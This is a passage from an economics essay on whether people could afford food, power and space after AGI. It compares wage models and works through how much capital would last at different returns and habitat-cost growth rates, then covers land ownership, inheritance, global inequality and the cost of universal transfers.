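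### Is land the whole disagreement?

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. In the proof, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and carries on as before. They could earn their old wages there, so if markets are efficient, they can't be earning less outside. As Restrepo says, the argument fails if the zone needs land, because its farmers would have to outbid data centres for their fields. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

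The fixed resource accounts for the difference between the two models in wages measured in goods. If c is zero in Barnett's formula, N^(−c) is 1 and wages don't change. Adding land with an exponent of c to Restrepo's production function multiplies the wage by the same N^(−c). People also live on land, so they are made worse off by higher rent as well.

Restrepo argues that even with land included, wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers get 60 and landowners 10. With c = 0.1 and a thousand times as much labour and capital, income grows to about 50,000, of which landowners get 5,000 and the original workers 30. Restrepo is right that the two groups together are far richer, with about 5,030 instead of 70. But workers who own no land have lost half their pay, and these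 are the workers Barnett warns about.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) had already modeled a collapse in wages without any shortage of land. It breaks work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing each one takes. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. At first workers benefit, because machines make the economy more productive and people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, where they are scarce.

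Once too few tasks that machines can't do are left to keep everyone busy, people have to compete with machines for automated tasks, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The more capital there is per worker, the later this happens. With one unit of capital per worker, the threshold comes when machines can do 50% of tasks, and with ten units it comes at 91%. In one example with ten units, wages climb steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated, then lose 85% of their value before the threshold, so the earlier wage trend alone would give almost no warning of the fall.

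Korinek and Suh also simulate four possible futures. If the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by 1% a year and never runs out, wages grow about as they have for the past century. If full automation arrives in 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before that point. If it arrives in five years, they collapse after about three. Their starting values imply that the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In the fourth case, a burst of automation eliminates many jobs but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about year nine, once enough new capital has built up to make workers scarce again. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise finds that labour income can survive as human tasks shrink towards zero, if capital grows fast enough or technology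 makes the remaining workers productive enough.

When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow-automation case, the most comfortable of these futures. After 25 years, workers earn no more than capital does, although many tasks remain that only people can do.

Trammell doesn't trust the level at which wages settle in this model, because it depends on an arbitrary choice about how to get from today's economy to full automation. A different choice could give almost any wage, so the two-thirds loss is an illustration, and the same formula could also produce a gain.

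But the mechanism is real, and Trammell describes a version of it. Suppose things can be produced either by machines alone or by people using tools. If the machines-only method becomes much more productive, investors move their money out of tools for people, and wages fall. In Trammell's example, if a third of the income from the human method goes to capital, a hundredfold improvement in the machines-only method cuts wages to a tenth of their previous level. Wages rise instead if the tools that people use improve just as fast.

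This exposes a second gap in Restrepo's proof. The proof starts from an economy with no computing, and its only inputs are computing and labour. Today's workers use tractors, lathes and delivery vans, which they or their employers have to finance. People who left for a zone without AGI would need this equipment too, and would have to pay as much to finance it as investors could earn by putting the same money into robots. Land is the main reason Barnett and Restrepo disagree, but workers can lose out whenever they depend on something that machines make more expensive to use.

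### The tailor and the machine

A popular reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine and a tailor can each make shirts or write reports.

| | Shirts in an hour | Or reports in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 |
| Tailor | 2 | 0.1 |

Suppose a machine sews shirts ten times as fast as a tailor and writes reports a hundred times as fast. In the time it takes to sew a shirt, the machine could write half a report. The tailor could write only a twentieth of a report in the time she takes to sew a shirt, so she has a comparative advantage in shirts. She needs ten hours to write a report. If she spends that time sewing 20 shirts and trades them at four shirts per report, she gets five reports. The machine's owner also gains, because he gives up only five reports for the 20 shirts. The machine could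 have written ten reports in the time it would have needed to sew them.

Even so, the tailor may not earn enough to buy lunch. The two shirts she makes in an hour save the machine six minutes, and nobody will pay more for them than the price of six minutes of machine time. If the machine rents for $3 an hour, she earns at most 30 cents an hour, or $600 for a 2,000-hour year. If the rent drops to 30 cents an hour, she earns at most $60 a year. Shirts get cheaper at the same rate, so an hour of her work will always buy two shirts, but food and housing may not get cheaper at all.

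The tailor might even get the best possible price. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one usually makes both goods and its own costs set the price. She could then trade each shirt for the full half a report and keep the whole gain from trade, but half a report would still be worth 30 cents.

Trade does guarantee that a worker won't be worse off than if she worked alone with what she owns. That could mean a decent life for someone with a field and a house, but someone with neither has nothing to fall back on. Barnett similarly observes that anyone can find a job if they will accept a low enough wage.

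### Workers that can be copied

Comparative advantage protects a worker's wages better when he works with skilled people than with AI, because skilled people are scarce. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires him, since every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't bill. An AI lawyer that needs more time can run a second copy on another chip. The rent on a chip then limits the assistant's pay, rather than the much higher fees a human lawyer would lose by typing.

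Copying also removes the lower limit on wages. Barnett argues that in an economy of humans only, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and labor would become scarcer. AGIs could keep multiplying until wages only just covered their own upkeep. An H100 uses about 20 cents of electricity an hour at the cost of off-grid solar power, plus the cost of replacing the chip, while a human needs $7.83 an hour. The brain uses energy very efficiently, but people sleep, get tired and lose concentration, so Barnett expects AGIs to get more work out of each unit of energy even on hardware no more efficient than the brain.

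Dealing with people also takes time. Somebody has to explain the job to the tailor, wait for the shirts and check the seams. If that takes more than six minutes of the machine's time for each hour she works, hiring her makes a loss even if she works for nothing. Textbook comparative advantage assumes that trading is free. Delays in dealing with people matter more as machines get faster, because a system could do a great deal in the minute it waits for a person to answer a question.

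Some people may be worth hiring because they are good at getting others to work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that pays a person more than the rental price of a machine only if the person's advantages, including skill at coordination, outweigh their weaknesses. As AI improves in the model, human coordinators move from teams of people to teams of AIs, which they make more productive, while people whose strength was producing things lose their jobs. The coordinators stay employed, but wages fall for both groups in the case the paper plots.

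### Customers who want a human

People could earn far more than a machine costs if customers wanted them because they are human. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), calls this kind of work the relational sector. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, waiters and performers, and Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in fields like these. Starbucks could have automated most of its coffee-making years ago. It tried running its shops with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas.

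Imas also has some experimental evidence that people value exclusivity and that AI takes part of it away. When people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to one made with AI. In another experiment, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't have it. These results are weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, where a patient or parent might well choose a robot if it did the job better.

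About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because people who could afford enough food spent their extra money on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, account for over 75% of such shifts between industries. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education than poorer ones do. If AI makes everyone richer, they might spend more of their money on other people's work.

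Trammell takes this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows that even a mild taste for human work could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so nobody needs human services to live well. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. If L stays at 1, people spend 12% of their money on human services when K is 2, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

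Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that everyone would eventually spend their money on singers, since a person can use only so many horses and yurts. That prediction would have missed cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although its fans are as loyal as any. People may also spend their money on other scarce things, such as land. Human services also take time to consume, and most people wouldn't sit through a mediocre film even if it were free. A human performance might one day seem just as mediocre compared with what machines can offer.

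Imas thinks performers are the wrong example, because care, education and hospitality are much larger. The American arts, entertainment and recreation industry makes up only 1.1% of the economy, and its wages less than 0.6%. Imas claims that labour's share of income will remain substantial, though not that it will stay at its present level, and concedes that land, energy and computing may take a great deal.

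Even a small share of total income could be enough for human workers to live on. The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year. If it grew tenfold and just 2% of income went to human workers, 170 million of them would earn an average of about $36,000 each. But a few famous performers could take most of that money, a possibility Trammell raises in the Forethought essay. Korinek and Suh suggest that demand for human workers could also come from jobs that societies reserve for people, such as priest or judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages in their model keep growing even after machines can do all work.

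Workers with no assets could cover food and rent from their wages only if enough owners of land and capital, or people who receive transfers from them, wanted services such as haircuts and lessons from a human. If a hairdresser and a tutor only pay each other, neither ends up with more money for the landlord.

### Wages and hiring in 2026

So far there is little sign of a collapse in employment or pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment at the firms it tracked rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because firms are hiring fewer of them. The gap shrinks after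 adjusting for education, and the study doesn't establish that AI caused it. Base pay has hardly reacted. Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic note that today's figures fit either a modest effect or the very beginning of an extreme one. In their extreme scenario, wages for office and professional work in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages for all other work are 34% higher, but almost all of the change comes after 2027. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, so even this scenario has plenty of work for people to move into. The long-run models cover what happens when that work runs out. In Korinek and Suh's version, wages can rise until shortly before then.

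## How much capital is enough, and whether it keeps pace

Someone with no wage, pension or public dividend has to live on what she owns. In the affordability test, w and T are then zero, which leaves rK ≥ h. She also has to reinvest part of what her assets earn so that her income grows, because food, power and space may cost more next year.

### The sum that lasts

If habitat cost grows at a yearly rate g, her capital has to grow at g as well. She must put gK back each year and can spend only the rest, so the test becomes

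(r − g) × K ≥ h, or K ≥ h ÷ (r − g)

Suppose h is $15,000, a little under the American poverty guideline, r is 5% and g is 2%. She needs $15,000 ÷ 0.03 = $500,000. In the first year that earns $25,000, of which she spends $15,000 and reinvests $10,000. She now has $510,000, and next year's bill of $15,300 is again 3% of her capital. This calculation assumes that she pays each year's bills at the end of the year. If she paid at the start, she would need 1 + r times as much. r and g must either both include inflation or both exclude it.

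| Return (r) | Growth of habitat cost (g) | Enough to live on for ever | Enough for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $500,000 | $290,000 |
| 30% | 10% | $75,000 | $74,500 |
| 30% | 29% | $1.5 million | $310,000 |
| 5% | 5% | no finite sum | $429,000 |

The top row is close to today's economy, since shares have returned roughly 5% a year above inflation over the past century.

A return of 30% with habitat cost rising 10% would fit a boom in which robots build more robots and land is still plentiful. Investors earn a lot because machines are scarce, while habitat cost rises more slowly because farmers and power companies can still expand supply. At those rates, a person could retire permanently on $75,000.

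If habitat cost rises by 29% a year instead, the same boom has begun to run short of land and power, and machines are bidding for nearly all of both. The owner of $1.5 million earns $450,000 in the first year but must reinvest all but $15,000 to keep pace with habitat cost. Small errors in the estimated growth rate also matter more. If habitat cost rose by 29.5%, she would need $3 million. In the earlier case, where land and power were less scarce, the same half-point error would raise the sum needed from $75,000 to only $77,000.

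When g is at or above r, any finite sum held in those assets eventually runs out. An economy could reach this point if profits on machines fell while rents kept climbing, which might happen in the long run that Barnett describes, where land and energy limit growth in everything else. It could also happen to one unlucky person during a boom if the returns on her assets were too low. Her money might still last her lifetime. With r at 5% and g at 8%, $1 million would last 39 years. $10 million would last 108 years, less than three times as long.

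### Retiring on what the machines earn

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how fast an economy might grow once computers could replace people. Hanson's model gives human labour a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. The human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a fall of about 35% a year. Before computers can replace people, the economy grows by

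(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once they can, labour's weight passes to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The economy then doubles every 18 months. Wages fall about as fast as computer prices, but income per person can still rise rapidly if people keep a constant fraction of all capital.

That "if" is an assumption, and meeting it would take a lot of saving. Hanson assumes steady interest rates and gives an example of investors whose choices would keep them steady. For these investors, the interest rate equals their impatience (the return they want just for waiting) plus the growth rate of their spending. With impatience of 3% and growth of 45%, the rate would be about 48%. To keep a constant fraction of all capital, people would have to reinvest 45 of those 48 points and live on the other 3, or one-sixteenth of their income.

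If habitat cost grew as fast as this economy, r − g would be 3% and a person would need $500,000, as in today's economy. If habitat cost grew by only 10% a year, she would need less than $40,000. Rapid growth therefore helps people who live on capital only if their cost of living grows more slowly than the economy. We can't tell from Hanson's model whether it would, because the model doesn't include land as a separate input, although output less than doubles when labour and capital double. The model also assumes that machines never wear out and that factories can produce them instantly.

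In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson expected the wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. He wrote that any small part of this wealth "should allow humans to live comfortably somewhere". They would probably have to live outside the robots' cities, because he expected rents in those cities to be too high for most people.

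Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains. In the book's introduction, humans live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy, which doubles about every month. At one doubling a month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year. If a person's wealth doubled every month and her habitat stayed at $1,250 a month, a starting fortune of $1,250 would cover it indefinitely. But if the habitat's cost also doubled every month, someone with $1 million in uninvested cash would run out in the tenth month.

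In a review of the book for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan found the growth claim absurd. Hanson supports it partly with estimates of how fast a 3D printer could make another 3D printer. Caplan replies that zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would get in the way, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Slower growth isn't necessarily bad for someone living on capital. It would lower r, but it would probably lower g too, and it would give her more time to notice that she owned the wrong assets.

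The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by comparing workers to horses. Cars replaced horses, and the American horse population collapsed. People could lose their jobs in the same way, but unlike horses, they own capital. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes Bostrom's claim that humanity's total income "would grow astronomically" even without wages, if people remained the owners of capital.

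According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom's forecast assumes cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong protection of property, as well as continued ownership. If every new person, brain emulation or AI receives resources from a common pool, Bostrom expects the population to grow until resources run short, and copying software is much faster than raising children. Even an astronomical total could then leave very little for each individual, unless parents paid for their own offspring.

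### Would returns stay high?

All these forecasts depend on owners continuing to earn good returns as the number of machines grows. The usual expectation is that returns will fall, because the trillionth robot has less useful work to do than the first. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, since machines could then replicate themselves, but fast growth at first doesn't guarantee that returns will stay high.

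*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that returns fall quickly when extra machines need extra workers. A tenth bulldozer is worth little to a firm with nine drivers. If robots can drive the bulldozers, returns fall much more slowly. The economist Brian Albrecht accepts this in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* but doubts that it is enough.

Albrecht starts with savers, who might want 3% to 5% a year to put off spending. They keep paying for new machines only as long as the next one earns more than that after wear and obsolescence. For capital to grow without limit, this must hold however many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy at any point could end that growth. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also find that automating nearly everything isn't enough by itself to send all income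 to the owners of capital.

Albrecht adds that fast progress makes machines lose value sooner. An AI chip might lose 5% of its value a year to physical decay and another 20% to 30% because better chips come out. If the total loss is 30% and savers want a 3% return, the chip has to earn 33% of its price each year to be worth buying.

Someone living on the income from such chips could badly underestimate how much capital she needs. If her habitat cost rose 2% a year and she took the 33% as her return, she would think $48,000 was enough. Her actual return is 3%, because the other 30 points only replace the value the chips lose, so she needs $1.5 million.

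Hanson's model includes part of this effect. With interest at 48% and computer prices falling 35% a year, a computer has to earn about 83% of its price each year. Investors in the model still buy computers because technology keeps improving at the same pace forever, but that pace can't last. *The Age of Em* itself calculates that a million more years of growth at the past century's rates would multiply the economy by about 10^3000, which seems physically impossible.

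People who live on capital could still support themselves if growth ended. If returns settled at 3% to 5% and habitat cost stopped rising, $300,000 to $500,000 would be enough. But these people would struggle to cover their costs if returns fell to that level while demand from machines was still pushing up the price of land and power.

### The landowners who missed the factories

Even if capital in general earns a good return, today's owners might not. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument by comparing humanity with Europe's landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, and the new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries, people who had often started with a single small factory or mine had overtaken them, in many countries without violence.

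According to Millidge, aristocrats fell behind because the valuable kind of capital changed. They owned farmland, while the best returns came from steelworks and railways. AI could leave the owners of today's shares and patents behind in the same way if most future wealth comes from things that barely exist yet, such as AI minds.

Millidge doubts that anyone can buy a little of everything, which would be the obvious way to keep pace. An index fund owns companies already on the stock market, while new firms often produce most of the growth in a technological revolution. Even now, no fund owns a piece of every start-up, and some start-ups need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

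Suppose capital as a whole returns 30% a year, but an index fund returns only 24% because a fifth of the gains go to firms it doesn't own. If habitat cost rises 10% a year, an investor in the fund needs $107,000, rather than the $75,000 they would need at a 30% return, which is a minor problem. If habitat cost rises 29% a year, no amount of money in the fund will last forever.

Millidge also thinks AI systems that could own property would build up their own wealth, even if people started with all the capital. They would know much better than human investors what an investment was worth, so they could keep some of the return and reinvest it. Factory owners had the same advantage over landlords. A medieval landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge the tenant nearly all of it, but a factory owner knew much better than the landlord what a site was worth, and kept what it earned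 above the rent.

If newcomers take 1% of all wealth each time the economy turns over, the original owners' share halves after about 70 rounds. If newcomers take half, as Millidge thinks they may do today, the original owners' share falls to about a thousandth of its starting size after ten rounds. If the economy also doubles in each round, owners whose share shrinks by 1% still nearly double their wealth, while owners whose share halves have the same wealth as before.

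This is strong evidence about people's relative share of wealth, but weak evidence about whether they could afford to live. Aristocrats lost their dominance, but they didn't generally starve. Millidge doesn't expect people to starve either, and thinks nearly everyone might live in abundance while humanity's share of wealth shrinks towards zero.

The comparison may also point to the wrong asset. Land lost its importance because a factory could produce far more per acre than a farm, and there was plenty of room for factories. In the long run that Barnett describes, machines have filled the available land, so an heir who still owned the family fields would be very well off.

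### What to own

The best asset for this purpose should do well if food, power and space become expensive, since that is when its owner will need the money. It may not be the asset with the highest average return.

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, prefers shares to bonds for anyone who expects AI to multiply the size of the economy, because a bond pays a fixed sum. If someone puts $500,000 into bonds paying 5%, and habitat cost then rises 10% a year instead of 2%, her money runs out after 21 years. She couldn't easily switch to a better investment either, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise. If the market rate rose to 30%, the price of a bond paying $5 a year forever would fall from $100 to about $17.

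Inflation-linked bonds would give only limited protection against rising living costs, because their payments follow the average price level, which can stay flat while food prices and rents rise. Bonds are more useful if the AI boom fails and share prices collapse.

A broad share index would capture much of the gains from a boom. It includes power producers and landlords as well as chip makers, so some of the extra money an investor pays for electricity would come back to her as dividends. It would exclude the private firms that worry Millidge, as well as land owned by families and governments. Alexander still favours index funds because the gains could be so large that it seems silly to risk missing them by trying to pick winners.

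AI companies could gain the most from the demand that pushes up the price of land and power, but their shareholders might not keep those gains. Alexander points out that the computer revolution did little for IBM in the end, and the internet did little for Yahoo. Nvidia might lose its advantage too, since a superintelligent AI could presumably design chips. Competition might also pass most of the benefit to customers.

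AI shares can also fall quickly. Suppose someone had exactly $500,000 in chip companies and the shares lost a quarter of their value in two months, leaving her with $375,000. If she then paid her $15,000 of bills and earned 5% a year after that, her money would run out after another 42 years instead of lasting indefinitely. Two bad months are a poor guide to the next 30 years of returns, and shares bought after a fall may do better than 5%. But a person who has to sell shares every year to buy food can't put off selling until prices recover.

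The value of people's capital might well fall just as their wages stop. *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs*, an online essay about the American economy, predicts a financial crisis soon after machines replace people in the typical job. Its author has begun slowly selling bank shares.

Hanson has proposed a cheaper way to prepare than saving the whole sum. In Overcoming Bias' *robots took most jobs insurance*, a seller splits a bundle of global share, bond and property funds into two claims. Workers buy the claim that pays out if robots take most jobs by a certain date, and investors buy the claim that pays out if they don't. Robots taking most jobs might be defined as the share of people in the labour force dropping from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. If traders thought the chance of this was 10%, and expected the funds to be worth the same either way, a worker's claim on $500,000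 of the funds would cost $50,000. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that people should arrange assets or insurance in advance, because the change might take only five years once it began. However, the insurance pays out in ordinary index funds, so it doesn't protect anyone against habitat cost rising faster than those funds.

### Owning the habitat itself

Owning land protects against rising rents almost by definition. American cropland now rents for about 2.7% of its sale price per year. If rents and land prices both rise by 29% a year, the owner earns nearly 32%. However fast rents and land prices rise together, the rent she collects keeps her return above the growth in rents.

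She could also use the land herself. The 0.52 acre that now feeds and houses one person would cost about $3,100 at the average cropland price. If rent rose to $100,000 an acre per year, owning that much land would save her the $52,000 a year that a tenant would pay. If she could live on food made with electricity, she would need only 0.025 acre, including her home, and could rent out the rest for $49,500 a year.

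A home owned outright protects its owner much less than this. The house and its solar panels take up 0.02 acre, and the other half acre is farmland that she rents indirectly whenever she buys food. Today the home matters more, because most of what people in rich countries spend on land goes towards a city plot. That would change if data centre companies started bidding for farmland. She would then need to own some farmland as well as a home, either directly or through shares in a fund.

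Land can lose value too. English farm rents fell in the late nineteenth century when cheap grain arrived from America, and food made with electricity could have a similar effect. But a landowner would lose money because food had become cheaper, so she would also need less money.

She would still have to pay for upkeep. A small house that cost $100,000 to build might need $1,000 of repairs a year. On the earlier figures for solar data centres, panels and batteries that supply a steady 1,000 watts would cost about $15,000 and last twenty years, which adds roughly $740 a year. She would also need water, and someone or something to work the field. Automation should make most of this cheaper.

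Property tax is a bigger problem, because it usually rises with the market value of the land. What buyers will pay for an acre depends on its rent and on how fast they expect the rent to grow:

price = rent ÷ (r − g + t)

Here g is the growth rate of rent and t is the yearly tax as a fraction of the price. The tax takes t ÷ (r − g + t) of the rent. A 1% tax takes about 5% of the rent when r − g is 20%, 25% when it is 3%, and 50% when it is 1%.

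With r − g at 3% and rent at $100,000 an acre, her 0.52 acre would be worth $1.3 million and the tax would be $13,000 a year. That is far less than the $52,000 she would pay in rent, but it is nearly as much as her entire habitat costs today, and it would keep rising. She might have to sell or let part of the land to pay the bill, even if nobody designed the tax to force her out. Some places limit this risk. California, for example, caps increases in a property's taxable value at 2% a year until it changes hands.

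### Spending too fast, and too many heirs

An owner can also run out of money by spending income she should reinvest. Suppose she has $500,000 earning 5% a year, and her habitat cost rises 2% a year. If she spends the full $25,000 every year, her balance stays the same, but her habitat cost reaches her income after 26 years. If she then spends only what she needs, the money lasts about another 32 years.

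The temptation to spend income that should be reinvested is greater in a boom. A person with $1.5 million, a 30% return and a habitat cost rising 29% a year has an income of $450,000, which makes her look rich. But she must reinvest $435,000 of it for her capital to keep pace with that cost, which leaves her $15,000 to spend.

Families can divide a fortune faster than it grows. Alexander describes a tycoon with four children, who each have four children, so each grandchild gets a sixteenth. A few generations later the heirs are ordinary middle-class people. Suppose a family's numbers double every 30 years, with r at 5% and g at 2%. Each member would need to start with about $2.4 million for the money to support the family forever, almost five times what one person needs. If the family quadrupled every 30 years, no sum would be enough.

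With r at 30% and g at 10%, even the family that quadrupled could manage on about $101,000 per member. So Alexander doubts that inheritance would break up the largest fortunes early in an AI boom, when returns might be enormous. Artificial wombs and robot nannies could change this, because a rich person might then have thousands of children.

If medicine greatly extended human life, owners would need surprisingly little extra money. With a 5% annual return and costs rising 2% a year, $290,000 lasts for 30 years and $500,000 lasts for ever. But a longer life would make losing the money to bad luck a much bigger threat. Someone with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has a 37% chance of keeping her fortune for a century, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of keeping it for a thousand years.

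Her children couldn't rely on an inheritance if she lived indefinitely. Alexander imagines a future in which people born before the boom have invested for a thousand years and the young have only a public dividend. A parent could avoid this by endowing each child at birth, as Bostrom proposes. But at 5% and 2%, she would need $1 million to support herself and one child for ever, and most people today own far less.

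### A balance that grows while it fails

A portfolio can keep growing for years while falling behind the cost of living. Suppose a retiree starts with $500,000 and earns 7% a year, while the combined cost of her food, power and space starts at $15,000 a year and rises 10% annually. After paying the first year's bills, she has $520,000. Her original savings would have covered 33.3 years of these expenses at the starting price, but her larger balance covers only 31.5 years at the new price. Her balance peaks at about $684,000 in year 13, and in year 26 she can no longer pay her bills.

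The main number to track is therefore K ÷ h, the years of habitat a typical portfolio could buy at current prices. A drop in share prices alone can lower it for a year or two. A fall lasting ten years or more, among people who spent only what they needed, would mean that capital was not keeping up with the cost of living.

The returns on other assets would help to explain why. If private AI firms were making fortunes while index funds lagged, owners would be in the position of Millidge's aristocrats. If farmland and power stations were earning far more than other businesses, people could still protect themselves by buying some before prices rose out of reach. Low returns on machines and rapidly rising rents would be the worst combination, because people who owned no land would have nothing left to buy that could catch up with rents.

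## People and countries that own little

The world's wealth averages about $62,500 per person, but the World Inequality Report 2026 finds that the poorer half of adults own only about 2% of the total. Divided among 4 billion people, that is $2,500 each, which earns $125 a year at a 5% return. If all wealth grew tenfold, the overall average would rise to about $625,000, but the poorer half would average only $25,000 each, which would earn $1,250 a year, and people who started with nothing would still have nothing.

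Most of these people now live on wages, their own or a relative's. If someone loses those wages and owns nothing, the affordability test becomes T ≥ h, so somebody else has to pay for everything. The International Labour Organization estimates that 3.8 billion people get no pension, child benefit or other social protection. The World Bank counts 1.3 billion adults without a bank or mobile-money account that could receive a payment.

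### Why owning nothing used to matter less

Piketty's best-known claim is that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work.

Suppose investors own $100 of machines that earn 5%, and they build another $100 worth. If the machines need workers and workers are scarce, the return might fall to 2%, which would cut the investors' income from $5 to $4. Wages would rise as firms competed for people to run the new machines, so workers who saved nothing would gain from the investors' saving.

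This correction does not happen if robots need no operators. A second $100 of robots might lower the return only to 4%, so the investors' income rises to $8 on their $200, and no firm has to raise wages to find staff. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates as evidence that capital has not been a close substitute for labour so far, at least in the United States. Capital has usually earned 20% to 40% of income in rich countries, and Trammell and Patel expect its share to approach 100% under full automation.

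### Who would own the robots

About 25% of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the listed shares that American households hold, while the poorer half own 1%. An average household in the top 1% gets about $2,700 in dividends for every dollar that an average household in the poorer half gets.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, the figure for incomes would rise to 0.75. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The American figure for listed shares alone is probably well over 0.9.

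Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, usually in the form of the family home. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy, because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want it. But they are comparing relative wealth, and a house that gains less value than stocks still provides shelter, though it doesn't pay for food. Owners could also sell while houses are still valuable. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy 68 acres of average cropland, over a hundred times the land needed to feed and house one person. Renters don't have this option, and many owners would have to repay a mortgage first.

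The private companies that index funds leave out may earn the best returns, and their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing value of ideas and software. Small investors can't judge what a secret technology is worth, so they offer less for it than large investors who can afford to investigate. In a very unequal economy, companies would also have less reason to list their shares, because ordinary savers would have so little to invest. Some of the largest companies are still choosing to list, and Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) mentioned three upcoming flotations of companies worth over a trillion dollars each. But the gains made before a flotation go to early investors, and a flotation doesn't help people with no savings.

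### Countries that own little

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers without good equipment, and could make those workers far more productive by importing existing machines and methods. Once machines can run without workers, this advantage disappears. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

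Losing wages could leave people hungry, though a permanent gap between countries need not. Suppose the average person in a country earns $1,500 a year, with $1,250 from wages and $250 from $5,000 of capital. If wages vanished, the country's capital would have to grow sixfold to restore the old income. Capital that returned 30% a year could grow that much in about seven years, but only if people reinvested all the returns and had something else to live on.

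Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel expect resources' share of income to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Habitat would probably be most expensive then too, so a country's land would matter a great deal. Chad has about 15 acres per person and could rent out most of it, even though much of it is desert. Bangladesh has about a fifth of an acre per person. That is less than half the land that feeds and houses one person today, but eight times what one person would need if food were made from electricity. Crowded countries with little capital would be worst off.

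### Forty trillion dollars a year

Paying each of the world's 8 billion people $5,000 a year would cost $40 trillion, a third of the world's yearly output of roughly $120 trillion. Each person would receive about three times the cost of a healthy diet. That is too little for someone living alone in a rich country, but prices are lower in most of the world and families share homes. Paying everyone the American poverty guideline of $15,650 would cost $125 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

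The table shows how the $40 trillion bill would change as the economy grew. In the middle column, land and energy make up a tenth of the original $5,000. Their price rises as fast as output, while the price of everything else stays the same.

| World output | Habitat cost stays at $5,000 | A tenth of it rises with output | All of it rises with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 33% | 33% | 33% |
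| Ten times larger | 3.3% | 6.3% | 33% |
| A hundred times larger | 0.33% | 3.6% | 33% |

The hopeful argument relies on the first column, where growth makes universal support almost free. In the middle column, the share of output needed for support falls but never goes below 3.3%, because the part that rises with output eventually makes up most of the cost. In the last column, growth doesn't help, because habitat costs $50,000 a year when output is ten times larger and $500,000 when it is a hundred times larger.

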